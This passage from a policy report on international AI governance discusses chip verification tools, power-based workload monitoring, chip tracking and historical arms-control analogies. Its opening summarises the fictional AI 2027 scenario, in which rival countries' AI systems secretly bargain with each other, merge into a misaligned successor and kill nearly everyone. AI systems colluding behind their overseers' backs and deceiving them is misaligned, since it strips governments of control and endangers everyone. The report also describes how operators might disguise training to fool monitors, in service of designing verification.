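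In fact the two countries' AI systems have made a deal with each other. Consensus-1 inherits a mixture of their goals, neither of which places any real value on people. Robots fill the economy until humans are in the way, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Until then, this arrangement would probably have met Krasner's definition of a regime. The governments had shared principles, rules and expectations, and a powerful system to enforce them. Inspectors could have confirmed that both countries were running the agreed system, but not that it was aligned, and complying with the treaty gave no protection if it wasn't. An AI treaty is therefore weaker evidence of safety if AI systems negotiated it, unless people can independently check whether those systems are aligned.

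*AI 2027* is fiction, and not everyone who wrote it expected events to move so fast. According to a note to the scenario, their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035, and they hope none of it happens. In AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two American rivals trail the leading company by only a month. With more companies, more AI systems might take part in such a bargain, and a treaty could reflect what the AI systems wanted from each other more than what governments wanted.

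### Which outcomes count as avoiding catastrophe

The treaty in *AI 2027* doesn't count for or against the claim that a regime is inevitable if humanity survives, because almost everyone dies anyway. A lasting tyranny is harder to classify. If "catastrophe" meant only extinction, humanity would have avoided it even under a permanent world dictatorship. A dictatorship that began as an AI treaty would then confirm the claim, though few people who hoped for a regime would regard it as a success.

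If permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe, worlds that end in it drop out of the calculation. Whether this strengthens or weakens the claim depends on how the tyrannies arose. Suppose that 120 free worlds have a regime and 80 have none, so the share with a regime is 60%. If another 40 worlds have a regime that has become a tyranny, counting them as survivors raises the share to 67%. If instead another 80 worlds are ruled by one country that used AI to dominate the rest without any agreed rules, counting them as survivors lowers the share to 43%. Alexander's estimates resemble the second case, since the claim looked stronger once worlds in which AI served abhorrent values counted as catastrophes.

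If only good futures count as having avoided catastrophe, the claim that a regime is inevitable if humanity survives could become true by definition. Someone who thought that no future was good unless all countries had a say in controlling AI would dismiss every counterexample, including a world in which one country controlled AI wisely and everyone else was free and prosperous. That world may be unfair, but humanity has survived in it without an international regime.

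In this report, damage counts as a catastrophe only if it is irreversible. If people could still reform or abolish a bad arrangement, their world has avoided catastrophe, whether or not it has a regime. Nobody can be sure at the time whether the damage is irreversible. The Soviet Union looked permanent to many of its citizens, and a world that seemed lost to tyranny might turn out, centuries later, to have avoided catastrophe.

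## What early governance research can change

Even if every world that survives powerful AI ends up with an international regime, research done today could change how many worlds survive. If better preparation raised the yearly chance of a regime from 1% to 1.5%, while the yearly chance of catastrophe stayed at 1%, the share of worlds that get a regime before a catastrophe would rise from 50% to 60%. Research could also affect the regime itself, including how strict it is, which countries belong, and what keeps it from being abused.

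### Tools that take years to build

Scher and Thiergart list verification tools that someone would have to start work on long before governments needed them. One is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what the chip is doing, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that adding such processors to existing chips would take one to three years, and that making new chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five, partly because the new chips would have to replace the old ones.

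Another tool is a data centre that both sides trust. If a state declared that its chips had spent a week on a permitted job, inspectors could re-run a small part of the job there and check whether the results matched. Both sides would need to be sure that no supplier had hidden a backdoor in the equipment, which might take years of joint work. Chips that can run AI models but not train them would need at least two years of development. They may be impossible to make, because a capable state might find a way to train on them anyway.

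Tracking chips requires less new technology but is also urgent. Existing chips have no secure way to report their location, so a government that doesn't record who owns them now may never find them all. It couldn't rely on electricity use to find hidden data centres, because a site with 5,000 top-end chips draws about 6 megawatts, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts.

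The value of an early start depends on when the tools are needed. Suppose a tool takes three years to build, a crisis is equally likely in each of the next ten years, and the will to act lasts only a few months. A project that starts today will be ready if the crisis comes in any of the last seven years. One that starts in three years will be ready only if it comes in the last four, and one that starts when the crisis hits will finish after the will to act has gone.

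Inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology by counting chips, installing security cameras and reading the code that developers run, and much of this could begin at once. But inspectors who read code learn secrets, so access can replace technology, as Scher and Thiergart hope, only with a great deal of political will.

Better tools would also allow a less drastic agreement, because governments that can't tell a forbidden training run from a harmless chatbot may have to shut down both. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned in August 2026 that without such tools, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

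### Six layers and the first tests

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check on anyone who uses thousands of AI chips for months. The paper calls these "layers" because each could in principle verify compliance alone, and using them together would guard against individual failures.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
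| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors compare the chips' activity with the declared work | Inspectors also need trusted computers to check the declarations |
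| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and hackers look for violations | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

If each of the six layers missed half of all violations and the failures were unrelated, only one violation in 64 would get past them all. But real failures would often be related. A government could evade the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the meters at the same time by giving a secret project to a few dozen loyal people in a hidden building that had no meters.

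Baker and colleagues think states could set up the three human layers with little preparation. The technical layers will probably be easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Some of that progress came in 2026, when two experiments tested whether an outsider could tell what a chip was doing from its electricity supply.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained AI models, ran them, or did other work. A classifier told these three activities apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

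They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing each on a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed ordinary use of a model with brief updates to a small set of added weights, and the classifier caught this only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the short dip in power during each update raised the figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a developer who evaded detection would still need more time.

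Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an idea from Scher and Thiergart's report. Inspectors record a chip's current while it does only permitted work, then investigate anything that later looks different, so they don't need to guess in advance how someone might cheat. Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 periods of training that he had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

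One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip, but inspectors who watched 10,000 chips separately at that rate would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would need a stricter rule or a way to combine the signals.

More seriously, the operator might cheat during the first recording. Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the roughly half an hour of recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught ordinary training more than 99% of the time, so testing it with ordinary training didn't reveal the fault. Human inspectors would therefore have to make sure that the first recording was honest.

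Chip tracking has progressed too. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal quickly. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100 chips, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

The American chip industry's association called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, that tracking was feasible. The act would require some way to check that nobody has smuggled exported chips to China. In November, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence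 bill. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the version passed in committee makes inspections optional and doesn't require them to be random, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence.

Larger trials have begun. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that re-runs declared work on a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but the design is still only schematic.

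FlexHEGs seem to have moved more slowly. According to the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, developers showed an early prototype in November 2024, but nobody was actively working on one when the post appeared. Secure hardware is expensive and earns little, so companies have little reason to build it unless someone else pays.

The field is tiny compared with the task. The Institute for Progress estimated that it had barely 50 people worldwide and that a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for help (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said the tools for deliberately slowing AI research did not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

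### Proposals for the day after

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht imagines heads of government responding to an AI crisis at a 2 a.m. meeting with hastily assembled advisers. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, he recommends having workable proposals "in the drawer" before such a crisis. He says each proposal should do one thing, use language that security or labour officials already know, and still be useful if leaders reject the others.

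Scher and colleagues have a draft agreement ready, but it is a large package whose parts depend on each other. Governments could still adopt some parts separately, such as rules for inspecting a suspicious data centre or protection for whistleblowers. Someone would first have to check which parts would work on their own.

Preparation could also settle when to act. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to work with AI companies on thresholds that would trigger a response if AI began to improve explosively. Resources would then move from automated AI research to safety work or to useful products. The institute doesn't ask anyone to commit to the plan now, because it thinks planning is the most valuable part.

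It is hard to show that a proposal written in advance caused an agreement. Before the September 2026 summit, the Center for American Progress suggested an "AI red phone" between Washington and Beijing, and the summit produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But hotlines are an obvious idea with a famous precedent, and the two governments may well have thought of one themselves.

### Experts who agree before their governments do

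A proposal is easier to accept if advisers on both sides already understand the problem the same way. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. In a 1992 article, he argued that such groups matter most when leaders are uncertain. A government that doesn't understand a problem can't easily tell what its interests are, so it asks experts, and their answer partly determines what it wants.

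Haas's best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean. Governments around the sea disliked and distrusted each other, but marine scientists and UN officials persuaded them that they shared a problem. He found that the countries where these scientists had gained influence in government did more about it.

Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons in the same year. In the late 1950s, a group of American strategists and scientists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and the research organisation RAND, worked out a theory of arms control. They argued that the two superpowers could remain enemies and still cooperate to make a surprise attack less tempting. Their theory implied that missile defences could be dangerous, because a country that felt protected might be more willing to strike first.

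Several members of this group joined the Kennedy administration, and others discussed their ideas with Soviet scientists at private meetings. The Soviet leadership was slow to accept these ideas. In 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral because they saved lives. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty that limited them. Adler argues that American experts had supplied the reasoning that both governments came to share.

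That is an impressive success for people who had no nuclear war to study and worked mostly from theory, as AI researchers must. But missile defences were also expensive and didn't work well, so the two governments might have limited them anyway. And experts don't always bring about a treaty, as the lack of one for coral reefs shows.

An equivalent community for AI may be forming. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as a suitable subject for joint research. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check, and how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

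Such research contacts can survive bad relations between governments. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes research ties that continued while cooperation on policy collapsed. But these contacts have limited effect if nobody in government can use the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that political will produces little when the agencies responsible can't follow through. AI experts also disagree about the danger far more than the marine scientists Haas studied disagreed about pollution, so governments can choose whichever experts suit them.

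### Choices that are hard to undo

Early decisions can matter more than later ones simply because they come first. Mathematicians illustrate this with a bag containing one red and one blue marble. Someone draws a marble at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first marble is red, the expected long-run share of red rises from 50% to 67%. If the bag has reached 51 marbles of each colour, drawing a red one raises the expected share only to about 50.5%.

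In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that institutions are often path dependent, meaning that they become harder to change over time, even if a different institution would have been better. This happens because setting up an institution is expensive, people learn its rules, and others make plans that depend on it.

The NPT, for example, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India, which first tested one in 1974, can join only by giving up its weapons. The definition suited the powers of the 1960s and has been practically impossible to change since. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it reserved the decisive votes for the countries that led in AI when it began.

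Technical choices can become fixed too. Chips sold without security features stay in use for years. A limit on the number of operations in a training run may remain in law long after better algorithms have made it useless, because officials and companies have built their procedures around it. So early research may be most useful when it corrects a rule before anyone adopts it.

### The experts who tried to catch nuclear tests

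In July 1958, scientists from the United States and three other Western-bloc countries met scientists from four Soviet-bloc countries in Geneva to consider whether anyone could catch a state that broke a ban on nuclear tests. They had seven weeks and were supposed to leave politics to the diplomats.

The scientists compared ways of detecting an explosion, such as by its sound waves, radioactive debris and ground vibrations. They proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships. The network would have a good chance of detecting explosions as small as one to five kilotons, well below the roughly 15 kilotons of the Hiroshima bomb.

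Underground tests were difficult to identify because their vibrations resemble those of earthquakes. The experts thought the network could correctly identify most earthquakes. But they expected that each year 20 to 100 earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion would remain suspicious, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

Both delegations signed the report. The next day President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and suspend American tests for a year, and talks began in October. Agreement among technical experts had turned the ban from a vague hope into something diplomats could discuss.

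The estimates for underground explosions rested largely on a single American test from 1957. The United States exploded more bombs underground in October 1958, and the results were much less encouraging. American scientists now thought the network could reliably identify underground tests only above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity might make its vibrations up to 300 times weaker. A later experiment found that the cavity made them about 70 times weaker, which was still a serious problem.

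When the Americans presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviet side suspected them of looking for a way out of the ban. The earlier agreement made the disappointment worse, because correcting a number now looked like breaking a promise. The United States responded by funding much more research on detection under a programme called Project Vela.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept three. The treaty they signed with Britain that August avoided the dispute by banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could monitor the others with its own instruments. It allowed tests underground.

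Detection limits therefore strongly influenced what the treaty covered, but other factors also played a part. People feared radioactive fallout, the Cuban Missile Crisis had shaken both leaders, and weapons designers wanted to keep testing somewhere. With enough trust, the difference between three inspections and seven might not have mattered much.

The gap in the treaty lasted, and the nuclear powers conducted more tests after 1963 than before, most of them underground. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force. Its monitoring system includes 170 seismic stations, almost exactly the number of posts the experts had proposed in 1958.

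The Institute for Progress and Amodo both cite Project Vela as a model for AI. The comparison is a good one, because the project began four years before there was a treaty to verify. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had to base their first estimates on a single underground test. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson similarly worked with a single type of chip, so negotiators who treated the figures of 97% or 99.9% as settled would risk the same kind of quarrel that arose over the Geneva estimates.

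One remedy is to look for ways to cheat on an AI agreement, the equivalents of Latter's cavity, before anyone signs it. The Institute for Progress proposes a competition in which teams run real AI work on their own small clusters under mock agreements. The organisers would pay teams for cheating without getting caught, and for proving that someone else had cheated.

### Leicht's case against building early

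Leicht doubts that countries can reach preventive agreements before they have political incentives to do so. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, he thinks the United States sees no need for a treaty and that model weights are too sensitive to show to outsiders. Smaller countries can't take the lead instead, because they have little leverage and any attempt may look like a trick to catch up.

He adds that governments disagree about how important AI is, and that each will change its mind as AI improves. The European Union began its AI Act as technical market regulation. When AI became a major political subject, ministers took over from officials, reopened settled questions and nearly abandoned the law. An international treaty would take longer to negotiate and face more of these reversals.

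Leicht's example is the naval race after the First World War. Good arguments for ending it had existed for years, but the powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. He concludes that AI agreements will also be narrow reactions to events, and that researchers should mostly prepare for those events instead of designing institutions that nobody wants yet.

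The naval treaty supports him on timing, but it also shows the value of preparation. When the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921, he had a detailed plan naming the ships each navy should scrap. The other delegations had expected a ceremonial speech. The final treaty followed much of his plan. Changed incentives made a deal possible, and Hughes's preparation helped determine its terms.

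Leicht's other favourite example is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It was narrow and reactive, as he says, but it relied on the IAEA, which had already been inspecting nuclear sites for decades. Without it, the negotiators would have had to set up an inspection agency during a crisis. An institution built early can therefore support a deal its founders never imagined, provided it has ordinary work to do in the meantime.

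Leicht and the people he criticises mostly agree about research. Both want experts to write proposals in advance and explain AI to governments that may later have to act. He is probably right that a campaign for a comprehensive treaty would have achieved little in 2025. Their disagreement is harder to settle for tools that take years to develop, such as secure chips, because work that starts only when governments want them will finish several years late.

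### Designs that AI may replace

Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's verification methods would work against superhuman AI, which is an obvious objection to this research. They still give early research some credit in Story 3, because it moved the debate in the right direction and prompted useful technical work. As governance researchers, they have an interest in this conclusion, and they offer no evidence for it beyond the story.

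A more convincing reply is that some results of early work don't depend on the design. An AI system could invent a better sensor in an afternoon, but it couldn't create missing records of who bought the chips five years ago. It also couldn't instantly give American and Chinese engineers years of experience working together. And a regime that begins soon would mostly have to deal with today's AI.

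The objection is stronger against slow projects. Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If it can, new secure chips might come too late, while power sensors and rules for inspectors could be ready. Anyone who finds this forecast plausible should favour work that produces results within a year or two, but not abandon the chips, since the forecast may be wrong.

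### The wrong rules, or too much power

Early work could also do harm by making a bad regime easier to set up. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving scattered AI chips into fewer, larger data centres and tightening export controls on countries that are not close American allies. This would make chips easier to monitor but also give a few companies and one government more control over them. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that stricter export controls could weaken American influence abroad and speed up China's chip production.

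Baker and colleagues worry that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would exempt smaller users of AI from verification and keep sensitive data on site wherever possible. They are especially careful about devices that can both check a chip and switch it off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown so that no government could disable a rival's data centres by itself.

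These safeguards are easier to add before a system exists. A government that can already switch off any chip in the world may not want to share that control. Early research can therefore either reduce or increase the danger of central power, depending on whether designers treat the safeguards as part of the design.

No device can correct a badly chosen rule. Baker and colleagues admit that inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a training limit without proving that the model was safe. Regular reviews would help, as would limits that expire unless members renew them. But if members couldn't agree on a new limit, the expiry of the old one could let a dangerous project go ahead. Negotiators could reduce that risk by keeping the old limit in force until members agree on a replacement.

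### Research that is useful in most futures

The Institute for Progress recommends measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. The ratings in the table use a similar test for different kinds of research. They are rough judgements based on the lead times and trials above.

| Research | If a crisis comes within two years | If rivals agree in five to ten years | If rivals never agree |
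|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Very useful | Useful | Useful for domestic law |
| Records of chips and their owners | Useful | Very useful | Useful for export controls |
| Security for model weights | Partly ready | Very useful | Very useful against theft |
| Power sensors and network taps | Partly ready | Very useful | Some use between companies |
| New secure chips | Too late | Very useful | Some use |
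| Short draft clauses for a crisis | Very useful | Useful if someone updates them | Little use |
| Plans for a large new organisation | Probably ignored | Useful if the politics fits | Little use |

Security for model weights is worth researching early because developers need it with or without an international agreement. If thieves copy a dangerous model, inspectors may lose their only chance to monitor its use, and without an agreement the thieves may be the country's main rival. Work on inspectors and whistleblowers is cheap and doesn't depend on a technical breakthrough. A government could also start this work at home, testing the rules on its own companies before asking a rival to accept them.

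Drawing up detailed plans for a new world organisation is the least useful work for now. These plans depend on guesses about which countries will lead, what AI will be able to do and what the founders will fear, and one wrong guess could make a plan useless. A few people should probably still keep working on them, because somebody needs to notice when the separate parts don't fit together.
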